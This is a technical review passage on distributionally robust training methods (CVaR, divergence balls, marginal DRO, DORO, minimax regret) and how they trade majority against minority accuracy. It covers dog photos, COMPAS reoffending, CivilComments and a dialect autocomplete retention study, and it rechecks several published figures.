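The Stanford Dogs data set has 20,580 photographs of 120 breeds. Duchi and Namkoong trained on 100 photographs of each breed. Since no breed was rarer than another, the minority was whichever breeds the model recognised worst. They described each photograph with 12,000 numbers computed by SIFT, a hand-designed method that predates deep learning, and trained one classifier per breed to separate it from the rest. They counted an answer as right if the correct breed was among the five highest-scoring breeds.

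ERM's accuracy was 28 per cent overall and 3 per cent on its hardest breed, below the 4.2 per cent expected from guessing five of the 120 breeds at random. Robust training raised these figures to 38 and 17 per cent. The two models may have different hardest breeds, but robust training also raised accuracy on the breeds that ERM had recognised worst. Accuracy on those breeds rose as ρ increased to 10 and then fell, which Duchi and Namkoong attribute to excessive caution. Some easy breeds may have lost accuracy, but average accuracy across the 119 breeds other than the hardest rose by about 10 points.

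Both sides could gain because ERM minimises the loss on the training photographs, not on new ones. Duchi and Namkoong conjecture that robustness acted here as regularisation, meaning that it kept the classifiers from fitting accidents of the training sample. For k = 2 and a radius small enough that every example keeps some weight, the worst-case loss is exactly

mean loss + √(2ρ) × standard deviation of the losses

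The ten people in the earlier example had a mean loss of 3.6 and a standard deviation of 3.50, so at ρ = 0.1 the formula gives 3.6 + 0.447 × 3.50 = 5.2, matching the earlier table. Robust training with a small radius therefore penalises models whose losses vary a lot. For such models, the training average is a less reliable guide to performance on new data. In *Variance-based Regularization with Convex Objectives*, Namkoong and Duchi built a training method on this relation that had lower test error than ERM on several classification problems.

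In that use, the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples, because it only has to account for sampling error. The radius has to stay fixed to protect a minority, since more data from the same population does not increase the minority's share of it. The dog classifiers kept improving up to ρ = 10, far beyond the small radii that the theory covers, so the theory supports the conjecture only loosely.

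Class imbalance may also explain the result. Each classifier trained on 100 photographs of its own breed and 11,900 of other breeds, so its own breed made up 0.8 per cent of the training data. Extra weight on high losses would partly correct that imbalance. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

Levy and colleagues trained linear classifiers for the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, using features from a pretrained neural network. Accuracy on the ten worst categories rose by about 4 percentage points, but this time average performance got worse, with accuracy falling by about 1 point and loss rising by up to 10 per cent.

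### Crime rates

Duchi and Namkoong predicted each community's rate of violent crime from its 122 attributes in the communities and crime data set, using absolute error as the loss. They made 50 random splits of 2,118 communities, each with 1,800 for training and 318 for testing. They compared robust training at k = 2, with radii from 0.001 to 10, to the lasso, ridge regression and the elastic net, three standard regularisers that limit the size of the coefficients.

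As ρ grew, the maximum loss fell and the median loss rose slowly, so predictions for a typical community became only slightly worse. Compared with the standard regularisers, the robust models had a similar or slightly higher median loss and a much lower maximum. Ordinary regularisation therefore cannot explain this result, though it might explain the result of the dog test. But the maximum is the loss for a single community out of 318, and it could just as easily be high because of an unusual year as because the model predicts poorly for that kind of place.

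### Choosing the degree of robustness

For these three tests, Duchi and Namkoong report results over a range of radii. They tested their rules for choosing ρ and k only in simulations.

The rule they call YSplit is the one that scores each model on the worst of five held-out sets, sorted by outcome. In the two-group simulation described earlier, which has 1,000 training examples, the groups differ in their coefficient on one of two covariates: it is 1 for the majority and 0.1 for the random 10 per cent minority. Let b be the model's coefficient on that covariate. Without noise, the majority's mean loss is ½(1 − b)² and the minority's is ½(b − 0.1)². With unlimited data, the methods compare as follows:

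| b | Method that chooses it | Majority's loss | Minority's loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | ERM | 0.004 | 0.328 | 0.036 |
| 0.82 | Loss-based DRO, tuned by YSplit | 0.016 | 0.259 | 0.041 |
| 0.55 | Loss-based DRO, at its most robust | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.101 |
| 0.10 | Maximin benchmark, with labels | 0.405 | 0 | 0.365 |

YSplit lowers the minority's loss by about a fifth and raises the average loss by about a tenth, in line with the modest improvement that Duchi and Namkoong report. It doesn't lower the minority's loss further because outcomes barely separate the two groups. Even in the middle fifth of outcomes, where the minority is most common, it makes up only 13 per cent. As b falls from 0.91, the loss in that fifth falls, but the loss in the top and bottom fifths rises because they consist mainly of majority members with large covariates. The losses are equal when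 b is about 0.82, and any lower b would raise the highest loss among the five sets.

YSplit thus assumes that the people for whom a model performs poorly are concentrated at particular outcomes. If they are spread evenly over the outcomes, each held-out set has the same mix of groups as the whole population, and the rule does little to favor a robust model.

The maximin benchmark, from Meinshausen and Bühlmann, uses the group labels to maximise the explained variance in the group where it is lowest. The minority's outcomes vary less, so there is less variance to explain, and the benchmark adopts the minority's coefficients. The majority's loss is then 0.405, higher than the minority's loss under ERM.

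The alternative to YSplit is to choose ρ and k by their loss on a small auxiliary sample from a group that does worse than average. Duchi and Namkoong tested this in a simulation with infinitely many groups, indexed by a number G between 0 and 1. The coefficient that previously differed between two groups is 0.1 + 0.9G here, and low values of G are rarer than high ones. The target is the group with G = 0, which never appears in training. They tuned on 100 examples with G = 0.5. They report good performance at G = 0 with a small rise in average loss, and describe YSplit as "somewhat conservative" in the same simulation.

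It worked even though the auxiliary group did not do worse than average. ERM sets b to 0.64, and the best value for the group with G = 0.5 is 0.55, so without noise that group's loss is 0.004, against an average of 0.036. It worked because the group's coefficient is on the same side of the ERM value as the target's. The value 0.55 is also the midpoint between the coefficients of the two extreme groups, 0.1 and 1, which is where loss-based DRO ends up at its most robust. Using 0.55 instead of the ERM value lowers the loss at G = 0 from 0.146 to 0.101 and raises the average to 0.041. An auxiliary sample with G = 0.8 would have favoured ERM, even though that group has a higher loss under ERM than the group with G = 0.5. The rule therefore assumes that the auxiliary group and the minority need the same kind of correction, which a developer who cannot identify the minority cannot check.

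### When the majority pays for nothing

In another simulation, Duchi and Namkoong trained classifiers on 100 examples, with a tenth of the labels flipped, then gradually rotated the true rule in the test data. With no rotation, ERM had the lowest mean loss and the most robust model, k = 1.5, had the highest. A large rotation reversed this order.

A radius that is larger than necessary has a similar drawback. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) separates the error of a robust method into a part that depends on whether the uncertainty set includes the target population and a penalty that grows with the size of the set. Once the set includes the target, the first part is zero, and increasing the radius further only adds to the penalty.

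A low k also requires more data. Duchi and Namkoong prove that, in the worst case, halving the estimation error of the robust loss takes about four times as many examples when k is 2 or more, and about eight times as many when k is 1.5.

Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, point out that training data alone cannot reveal how much a future population will differ, so they choose the degree of robustness on validation data. They trained linear classifiers on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, and divided the comments into 16 groups by the identity mentioned and the label. These are the mean results of 20 runs:

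| Method | Mean accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 89.1% | 2.2% |
| CVaR | 83.5% | 23.0% |
| Divergence ball, k = 2 | 79.8% | 24.7% |
| Group DRO | 77.0% | 45.6% |
| Group DRO with their added protection | 82.8% | 51.6% |

Choosing the ball over CVaR lowers mean accuracy by 3.7 points and raises worst-group accuracy by only 1.7 points, well within the variation between runs. Plain group DRO has lower accuracy on both measures than their version, which discards extreme comments and also guards against a small share of arbitrary ones within the remaining range. Discarding extreme comments alone did not improve group DRO.

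### Rules from 2025 and 2026

Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, adapt the idea behind YSplit to images. Their uncertainty set allows for changes within each labelled group, up to a radius that is larger for smaller groups. To choose the overall scale, they arrange each group's images along a line by similarity, hold out the top and bottom fifths in turn, and pick the value that gives the highest minority accuracy. Among waterbirds, one end of the line has mostly long-beaked birds and the other mostly short-beaked ones. The procedure finds hard cases without relying on outcomes, but it needs group labels and assumes that future changes will resemble the variation already in the data.

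The exact radius sometimes matters little. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) used a radius of 0.2 for every data set because worst-group validation accuracy on the Adult income data hardly changed over the radii tested. Accuracy could still be more sensitive to the radius on other data sets.

*Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* reports a simulation in which the minority made up 5 per cent of the training population and α was set to 1, 0.4, 0.2 or 0.05. Models trained with smaller values ranked patients in the worst-off group more accurately by risk, and the overall ranking got slightly worse only at 0.05. However, the minority made up 20 per cent of the test population, so its improvement counted four times as much in the overall figure as it would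 have in the training population.

Other recent rules calibrate the radius so that the uncertainty set contains the true population with a stated probability. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) derives such a radius from a separate calibration sample, and the radius shrinks to zero as that sample and the number of simulated scenarios grow. Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, trains one model to predict the population and another to predict the radius. In tests on inventory and investment problems, calibration made the sets more reliable but did not always lead to smaller radii or better decisions. Both methods guard against error in estimating the whole population. Even when that estimate is perfect and the first method's radius has fallen to zero, a minority within the population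 can still have a high loss.

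## Noisy data and the prediction of reoffending

Loss-based DRO puts weight on high losses even when they come from unpredictable or wrongly recorded outcomes. If noise accounts for most of the highest losses, robust training can produce higher error than ERM for the minority, and sometimes for the majority too.

### Noise on the majority's side

Duchi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single covariate, X, which is spread evenly between −1 and 0 for 15 per cent of people and between 0 and 1 for the other 85 per cent. The outcome is |X| for the minority and |X| plus noise with a standard deviation of 1 for the majority. The model is a straight line through the origin, and its loss is the absolute error. The best slope is 1 for the majority and −1 for the minority.

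With slope s, the error for a member of the minority is (1 + s)|X|, and |X| averages one half, so the minority's mean loss is (1 + s)/2. With b = 1 − s, the majority's mean loss is

((1 + b²)(Φ(b) − ½) + bφ(b)) / b

where φ is the normal density and Φ(b) the share of a standard normal variable below b. As b approaches zero, this approaches 0.80, the average size of the noise. With unlimited data, the methods compare as follows:

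| Slope | Method that chooses it | Minority's loss | Majority's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | Loss-based DRO, α = 0.038 or less | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.73 | Loss-based DRO, α = 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| 0.66 | ERM | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 0.63 | Group DRO | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 0.38 | Marginal DRO, α = 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| 0.10 | Marginal DRO, as α approaches zero | 0.55 | 0.90 |

Two of these figures differ from the paper's. Duchi and colleagues give the ERM slope as 1, but the average loss is lowest at 0.66. Lowering the slope slightly from 1 barely raises the majority's loss, because the added error is so much smaller than the group's noise. They also write that the slope with the best uniform performance is near 0 and gives the two groups similar losses. At 0 the losses are 0.50 and 0.92, and they are equal at 0.63. A slope near 0 does suit a different criterion, which is to limit the expected loss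 at every value of X. At a slope of 0.10, the expected loss is the same at X = −1 and X = 1, the two hardest points, so no value of X has an expected loss above 1.10.

ERM therefore treats the two groups almost equally here, and loss-based DRO makes things worse for the minority. Among the 15 per cent of people with the highest losses under the ERM model, about 13 per cent belong to the minority, which is less than its share of the population. The rest are majority members with unusually large noise. Because DRO concentrates on this high-loss group, it moves the slope towards the majority's, to 0.73. The mean loss of the worst-off 15 per cent is then about 1.87, and most of that loss would remain whatever the slope.

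A smaller α is even worse. At slope 1, no member of the minority has a loss above 2, but 3.9 per cent of the population are majority members whose noise is larger than 2. When α is 0.038 or less, the worst-off fraction contains nobody from the minority, and training produces the slope that is best for the majority alone. The minority's loss is then a fifth higher than under ERM.

### Marginal DRO, step by step

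Marginal DRO first replaces each person's loss with the expected loss of everyone who has the same covariates. It then takes the CVaR of those expected losses:

minimum over η of { η + E[(E[loss | X] − η)₊] / α }

In the example with one slope, at α = 0.15, the minority makes up about a third of the worst-off by this measure, and majority members with X above 0.88 make up the other two thirds. Compared with ERM, the minority's loss falls by 0.14 and the majority's rises by 0.04. The majority then has the higher mean loss, because the method protects regions of X without using information about which side of zero each group is on.

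The expected loss is hard to estimate. If each value of X has several outcomes, as when many annotators label the same item, a developer can average them. But most data sets have one outcome per person, and often no two people have identical covariates. Duchi and colleagues therefore assume that the expected loss is smooth, meaning that it differs between two people by at most a constant L times the distance between their covariates. The weights in the worst permitted population then have to vary smoothly too, so the method cannot put a large weight on one person whose loss is high by chance and none on another with nearly the same covariates.

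The version that a computer solves can move some of a person's loss to other people, with a penalty that grows with L and with the distance between them. This largely removes a high loss surrounded by low ones but leaves a cluster of high losses. Only the loss still above the cut-off η counts towards the objective. If L is zero, moving loss carries no penalty and the method becomes ERM. If L is very large, no loss is moved and the method becomes loss-based DRO. Duchi and colleagues also square the excess over η before averaging, which makes the objective an upper bound on the CVaR and easier to estimate. The computation has a variable for every pair of people, or 25 million for 5,000 people.

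Their guarantee for this version is weak when there are many covariates. With d covariates and n examples, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(d+1)), so with ten covariates, halving it takes about 2,000 times as many examples. They also prove that the estimate is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, up to an error that shrinks as n^(−1/4) whatever the number of covariates, so halving that error takes 16 times as many examples. In simulations that extended the example, the method did better than either bound suggests. With up to ten covariates, it clearly beat ERM and loss-based DRO from about 500 examples, and with 50 covariates it beat both above 1,000. The comparison measured loss on the worst 5 per cent by covariates, which is close to what marginal DRO minimises.

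All of this assumes that people with the same covariates have the same expected loss in every group. In a model of reoffending, two people may have committed the same type of crime but differ in income or education, which the data omit and which may vary with race. Duchi and colleagues extend the method to such hidden confounders by assuming that they shift the expected loss by at most δ. They add a penalty that grows with δ to every transfer of loss, so the method averages losses across people less. The method reduces to ordinary marginal DRO at δ = 0 and to loss-based DRO when δ is very large. In a simulation with a known confounder, a larger δ generally lowered the worst-case loss when the confounding was strong. With real data, a developer has to guess δ because the confounder is unobserved.

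### Predicting reoffending

The COMPAS data set contains records of convicted people, with the crime, some demographic attributes and whether each person reoffended. Duchi and colleagues trained linear classifiers on it with α = 0.4, using 100 random splits into 70 per cent for training and 30 per cent for testing. The models had access to the demographic attributes, but training did not use them to define groups. For each of seven yes-or-no attributes, they measured the error of whichever side did worse. The ERM column gives that error in per cent, and the others give the change from it in percentage points:

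| Attribute | ERM | Loss-based DRO (CVaR) | Loss-based DRO, squared excess | Marginal DRO, L = 0.01 | Marginal DRO, L = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 37.7 | +5.8 | +10.0 | −0.7 | −1.1 |
| Young | 44.6 | +1.2 | +4.0 | +1.4 | +0.4 |
| Black | 37.7 | +5.2 | +9.7 | −1.0 | −1.4 |
| Hispanic | 37.5 | +7.4 | +9.6 | −1.7 | −2.1 |
| Other race | 37.9 | +6.6 | +10.9 | −2.4 | −2.6 |
| Female | 37.5 | +5.9 | +9.2 | −1.5 | −1.9 |
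| Misdemeanour | 37.6 | +5.1 | +9.0 | −1.5 | −1.8 |

Loss-based DRO raised the worse group's error on every attribute, usually by more than 5 points. Marginal DRO lowered it by 0.7 to 2.6 points on six attributes but raised it on the seventh, "young", which had the highest error to begin with. Duchi and colleagues write that the largest reduction, 3 points, came on the split between young and old, but in their table it came on "other race".

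The smaller L, which is closer to ERM, gave the better result throughout. This suggests that only a small amount of robustness was useful on this data, at least for a linear model.

The results include only the worse group's error, so the change in the better-off group's error is unknown. The better-off group's error cannot be higher than the worse group's, so under marginal DRO with L = 0.001 it averaged at most about 36 per cent on most attributes. It could still have risen by several points if it was low under ERM.

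### Word similarity and wine

Noisy training data do not always make loss-based DRO worse than ERM. In one of the other two tests on real data, Duchi and colleagues used WS353, a set of word pairs that 13 people rated for similarity from 0 to 10. They trained on 1,989 individual ratings and tested against the average rating of each pair, which removes most of the disagreement between raters. All the methods had a low average error, but on the hardest 5 per cent or so of pairs, ERM was little better than random prediction. Loss-based DRO nearly halved the error on those pairs, and marginal DRO lowered it further.

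In the wine test, the models learned from the chemical measurements and quality scores of 1,500 red wines and were tested on white wines. Marginal DRO had a lower loss than ERM and loss-based DRO, both on all the white wines and on the fractions with the highest individual losses, which loss-based DRO targets. But white wines are not a subpopulation of red wines, so the theoretical guarantee does not cover them, and the experiment does not measure whether accuracy on red wines fell.

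### Counting mistakes

The digit tests already raised a further problem for classification. If every loss is 0 or 1, the model with the fewest mistakes is also the most robust. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved this for divergence balls in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, before most of this work. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) shows that, with such losses, the CVaR at level α is the error rate divided by α, capped at 1.

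A model of reoffending that is wrong 38 per cent of the time has a CVaR of 0.95 at α = 0.4, and any model that is wrong at least 40 per cent of the time has a CVaR of 1. *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (2024) makes the general point that once every available model's error exceeds α, they all have the same CVaR, however inaccurate they are.

In practice, developers train classifiers on a smooth loss that depends on the classifier's confidence as well as its correctness. For such losses, Hu and colleagues prove that robust training can produce the same predictions as the most accurate classifier for the training population if the model can take any shape and the data are unlimited. They also prove that, for a limited model, any solution of the robust problem is a stationary point of average-loss training with a steeper loss, which grows faster for large mistakes and is more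 sensitive to outliers.

They tested linear classifiers on eight data sets, four of them grouped in two different ways, giving 12 comparisons. Loss-based DRO had a higher average error than ERM in all 12. It also had a higher error in nine of them when whole groups were reweighted in the least favourable way. On a set of letter images divided into sub-categories, average error rose from 17.5 per cent with ERM to 28.0 per cent with DRO, and the reweighted error rose from 52.1 to 60.1 per cent.

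Their remedy was to reweight only whole groups during training. This lowered the reweighted error and raised average error in 11 of the 12 comparisons each. On the Adult income data, with the two income classes as groups, the reweighted error fell from 30.4 to 19.1 per cent and average error rose from 15.3 to 18.7 per cent.

Loss-based DRO can still be useful for classification despite these theorems. A limited model trained on a steeper loss can learn a different boundary between the classes, and CVaR raised worst-group accuracy in the CivilComments test described earlier. *Boosted CVaR Classification* also proves that a randomised model can achieve a lower CVaR than a deterministic one. Suppose two classifiers each get 10 per cent of cases wrong, with no overlap. Either one alone has a CVaR of 1 at α = 0.1. Choosing between them at random for each case keeps the average error at 10 per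 cent but spreads it over 20 per cent of cases, each with an even chance of a mistake, so the CVaR of the expected losses is 0.5.

### Wrong labels

A mislabelled example has a high loss under a good model, and training that lowers this loss makes the model worse. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of such examples on COMPAS, using a small neural network and four overlapping groups defined by race and sex. On the original data, both CVaR and a divergence ball had lower accuracy than ERM, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. The researchers then removed 1,000 of the 5,049 training examples in five rounds, each time discarding the 200 with the highest loss under ERM. Both robust methods did well and were stable on the remaining data. After the researchers flipped 20 per cent of the remaining labels, ERM's accuracy hardly changed, but the robust methods became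 inaccurate and unstable again.

The flipped labels are good evidence that noise causes the instability. The removal step is harder to interpret because the 1,000 hardest examples may include people for whom the model performed badly as well as people with wrong records.

Their method, DORO, builds the removal into training. In each batch it ignores a fraction ε of examples with the highest losses and applies CVaR or a ball to the rest. Among the ten people in the earlier example, ignoring the one with a loss of 12 lowers the CVaR at α = 0.2 from 10 to 6.2. These are the accuracies for the methods based on CVaR and on a ball with k = 2, each tuned for the highest worst-group accuracy:

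| Data set and method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, ERM | 69.3% | 68.8% |
| COMPAS, CVaR | 68.5% | 68.2% |
| COMPAS, CVaR with DORO | 69.4% | 69.1% |
| CivilComments, ERM | 92.0% | 64.6% |
| CivilComments, CVaR | 89.1% | 63.9% |
| CivilComments, CVaR with DORO | 90.5% | 68.0% |
| CelebA, ERM | 95.0% | 53.9% |
| CelebA, ball | 83.9% | 67.8% |
| CelebA, ball with DORO | 82.2% | 68.3% |

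On COMPAS and CivilComments, plain CVaR had lower accuracy than ERM both on average and for the worst group, so it did not trade one for the other. On CelebA, a set of face photographs that the model sorts by whether the hair is blond, the ball raised worst-group accuracy by 14 points and lowered average accuracy by 11. DORO with the ball slightly lowered average accuracy on CelebA, although Zhai and colleagues write that DORO improved both measures on every data set.

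Loss-based DRO does much less harm on COMPAS in Zhai and colleagues' experiments than in the linear models of Duchi and colleagues. Zhai and colleagues chose α and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels, which lets a developer avoid the worst models. They found no satisfactory way to choose without those labels. Their neural network trained with ERM also had a worst-group error of about 31 per cent, lower than the linear models reached with any method on any of the seven attributes. The groups differ, so the comparison is rough, but changing the model may have helped more than changing the objective.

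DORO cannot distinguish mislabelled examples from examples of a neglected minority. The smallest group in the CelebA test made up about 0.8 per cent of the data, so a filter with ε = 0.01, a setting Zhai and colleagues used in several tests, could discard the whole group. Worst-group accuracy rose with ε up to 0.005 and then fell. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) criticises the algorithm because it is not guaranteed to converge and can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) had already added the same kind of filter to a smoother robust method and analysed its convergence.

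Most newer methods use a small clean sample to tell noisy examples from hard ones. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) weights training examples by how they affect the model's performance on a sample with reliable group labels. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when up to 40 per cent of the labels outside that sample were wrong, and almost all the mislabelled minority examples got a weight near zero.

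*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) considers wrong labels that occur only in minority groups. In its Waterbirds example, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. If someone labels a waterbird on land as a landbird, the label matches the background, so the example can have a low loss and teach the model to rely on the background. Regardless of their loss, the paper's method gives more weight to training images that resemble clean validation images of the same class, mainly from the minority groups. It kept worst-group accuracy high under this kind of noise, while the accuracy of a method designed to correct wrong labels fell substantially.

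Using labelled groups reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a group's mean loss still includes its noise. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm whose worst-group loss stays within a constant factor of the best possible under arbitrary label noise, but only for a single artificial neuron. In November 2026, *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, which concerns language models, still described robust training as sensitive to outliers. It cites DORO's filtering as a reason to combine such training with older statistical methods for noisy data.

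### Subtracting the loss that no model can avoid

Alekh Agarwal and Tong Zhang proposed a different correction in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*. A model's regret on a group is its loss on that group minus the lowest loss any available model could achieve on it. Minimax regret chooses the model whose highest regret across groups is lowest, so a group gets no extra weight for noise that affects every model equally.

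In their example, the outcome in one group is always 0.1, and in the other it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The developer can predict either 0.3 or 0.6 for everyone, and the loss is the squared error:

| Prediction | Loss, constant group | Loss, noisy group | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Group DRO selects 0.6 because this reduces the highest group loss from 0.29 to 0.26. The noisy group's loss falls by 0.03, while the other group's rises by 0.21. Minimax regret selects 0.3.

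Later work has confirmed the difference in other settings. In simulations for *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024), group DRO and minimax regret gave the same model when all groups were equally noisy. As some groups became noisier, the group DRO model moved towards them and its highest regret rose substantially, while the minimax regret model did not change. *Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data* (2024) makes the same argument for medical or social trials run at several sites, where a few noisy sites can dominate the worst-case loss.

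In *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to random forests, which average many decision trees. They prove that no mixture of the training groups has higher regret than the single group with the highest regret, as is already known for ordinary losses under group DRO.

Minimax regret has its own weakness, which Agarwal and Zhang illustrate with three models. The first has a loss of 0 on group A and 1 on group B, the second 0.5 on A and 0.9 on B, and the third slightly more than 0.5 on A and 0.4 on B. Group DRO chooses the third, which is almost as good as the second for A and far better for B. Minimax regret chooses the second because it compares each model's loss on A with the first model's loss of 0, even though neither method would choose the first model. Such a standard can also be an artefact of overfitting, especially for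 a group with few examples. Minimax regret also needs a list of groups, or of other possible reweightings, and an estimate of the best achievable loss for each.

Minimax regret can also raise the majority's loss much more than group DRO does. In the example with one slope, the lowest possible loss is 0 for the minority and 0.80 for the majority. If the two groups are labelled, minimax regret gives a slope of −0.48, at which each group's loss is 0.26 above its own minimum. Compared with ERM, the minority's loss falls from 0.83 to 0.26, and the majority's rises from 0.81 to 1.06.

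## An autocomplete system whose users can leave

In all the tests so far, the model's performance did not change the population. Hashimoto and colleagues study a service whose users leave if its predictions are poor, and whose developer retrains the model on those who stay. A minority with a high loss then shrinks, so it has less weight the next time the developer minimises average loss, and its loss rises again. They call this disparity amplification. When users can leave, those whom robust training keeps might later make up for the majority's higher loss.

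### The retention model

Let λ be the expected number of users from one group and R their mean loss under the current model. In the next round, the group's expected number of users is

λ · ν(R) + b

where the retention function ν gives the fraction of users who stay, which falls as the loss rises, and b is the number of new arrivals. If the loss stays the same, the group settles at b/(1 − ν(R)) users. With 1,000 arrivals a round, that is 2,000 users at a retention of 0.5, 5,000 at 0.8 and 50,000 at 0.98.

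A fixed point is a set of group sizes that repeats itself from one round to the next. It is stable if small disturbances die out and unstable if they grow. Hashimoto and colleagues show that ERM can be unstable even when it starts with K groups of equal size and equal loss. This happens if

ρ(∇L H⁻¹ ∇Lᵀ) > K(1 − ν(R)) / |ν′(R)|

On the left, ∇L contains the gradients of the groups' losses, H is the curvature of the average loss, and ρ is the largest eigenvalue. The left side measures how much the groups' losses change when the groups' shares change. The right side is small when users are very sensitive to loss.

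Their example is a model that outputs one number θ for everybody, with squared error as the loss. The right number is −1 for one group and 1 for the other. The fraction of users who stay each round is ν(R) = e^(−R), so at θ = 0, where both groups have a loss of 1, 37 per cent stay. The slopes of the two losses there are 2 and −2, and each has a curvature of 2, so the left side is (4 + 4)/2 = 4. The right side is 2(1 − e⁻¹)/e⁻¹, or about 3.4. The left side is larger, so the fair solution is unstable.

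Suppose one group is larger than its balanced size by a small fraction δ and the other is smaller by the same fraction. ERM moves the model a distance δ towards the larger group, whose loss falls to about 1 − 2δ, so its retention rises by a fraction 2δ. Because the group was already larger by δ, the number of users who stay is a fraction of about 3δ above the balanced figure. Those who stay make up only 37 per cent of a balanced group, and both groups gain the same number of new users, so the imbalance after one round is 3 × 0.37 = 1.10 times the old one. At that rate, a 51–49 split becomes three to one within 40 rounds. Eventually the model outputs the larger group's number, and the smaller group has a loss of 4 and keeps only 2 per cent of its users from one round to the next.

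The result is even worse with absolute error. ERM then picks the median, which is the larger group's number whenever the groups differ in size, and no retention function can make the fair solution stable.

### The chi-square guarantee

As a remedy, Hashimoto and colleagues apply loss-based DRO in every round, without group labels, using a chi-square ball (the divergence ball with k = 2). They prove that the mean loss of any group with share α is at most the worst-case loss over a ball of radius (1/α − 1)². Reweighting the population to include only that group multiplies each person's weight by at most 1/α. If the group is no more than half the population, the squared relative change in anyone's weight is therefore at most (1/α − 1)². The chi-square distance is the average of these squared changes, so the group lies within the ball.

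As noted earlier, a radius of 1/α − 1 would be enough. The difference matters most when the loss simply counts mistakes:

| Group's share α | Radius in the theorem | Radius needed | Overall error at which the theorem's bound reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16 | 4 | 5.9% |
| 0.1 | 81 | 9 | 1.2% |
| 0.05 | 361 | 19 | 0.28% |

At the error rates in the last column, the ball contains a population made up entirely of mistakes, so the bound on the group's error is 100 per cent. With the smaller radius, the bound reaches 100 per cent only when the overall error reaches α.

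Even with the smaller radius, the bound is loose when losses vary more within groups than between them, though it is tight when everyone in a group has the same loss. Hashimoto and colleagues describe the worst case as a group with a low average loss that contains a few people with very high losses, about as many as the whole minority.

A group stays protected over many rounds only if its share of users stays above α, the minimum share for which the developer set the radius. Their condition for this assumes a floor on every group's departure rate. The protected group may leave at a rate no higher than that floor multiplied by the group's share of arrivals and divided by α. For example, a group with 20 per cent of arrivals may leave at up to twice the floor if α is 10 per cent. DRO guarantees that the group stays within this limit only if the worst-case loss it reaches is low enough, which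 they acknowledge is hard to verify in practice.

### A simulation and a survey

The simulation has two groups that one linear classifier can serve well, although the best classifier for either group alone is right only half the time for the other. Each group starts with 1,000 users and gains 1,000 a round, and the fraction who leave each round equals the model's error rate on that group. Under ERM, chance differences eventually led the model to favour one group, and in most runs the other group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. Under DRO, that group's accuracy stayed near 0.8. By the formula above, a group settles at 5,000 users if its accuracy is 0.8 and at 2,000 if it is 0.5.

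The autocomplete test used 366,361 tweets in two dialects, African-American English and Standard American English. Simple models were trained to predict each word from the one before it, with African-American English making up 10, 40, 50, 60 or 90 per cent of the tweets. Training on each mix with ERM and with DRO produced ten systems. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, then retyped ten tweets in an assigned dialect with the help of one of the systems. The test collected 1,000 survey responses, 50 for each combination of system and dialect.

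Under DRO, median satisfaction for the minority dialect rose from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, and retention rose from 0.70 to 0.85. Both fell slightly for the majority dialect. Satisfaction ended up higher for the minority dialect than for the majority, apparently because workers valued help with slang more than help with common words.

The researchers measured "retention" by asking workers whether they would use the suggestions for their own writing, yes or no, and "satisfaction" by asking how happy they were with the paid task. None of these workers actually left a service or came back to one. The researchers also assigned the dialects, so a worker retyping African-American English did not necessarily speak it. The long-run results come from a simulation, in which Hashimoto and colleagues interpolated the survey answers between the five mixes and fed them into the retention model.

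### When the majority's loss pays for itself

If the minority's retention stayed at 0.85 instead of 0.70, its long-run numbers would double, from 3.3 rounds' worth of arrivals to 6.7. But departures compound for the majority too. If the minority makes up a tenth of arrivals and the majority's retention is 0.80, a fall of only 1.6 percentage points in that retention would cancel the gain in total users.

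Whether robustness pays depends on the shape of the retention function. Suppose it lowers the minority's error from 50 to 20 per cent and raises the majority's from 2 to 4 per cent, with 1,000 arrivals a round in each group. The long-run numbers under two departure rules are:

| Departures each round | Majority users | Minority users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the error rate | 50,000 → 25,000 | 2,000 → 5,000 | 52,000 → 30,000 |
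| 5 per cent, plus the square of the error rate | 19,800 → 19,400 | 3,300 → 11,100 | 23,200 → 30,500 |

Under the first rule, the two extra points of error double the rate at which majority users leave and halve the group's size. Under the second, most majority users who leave do so for reasons other than error, so a little more error has little effect on the group's size.

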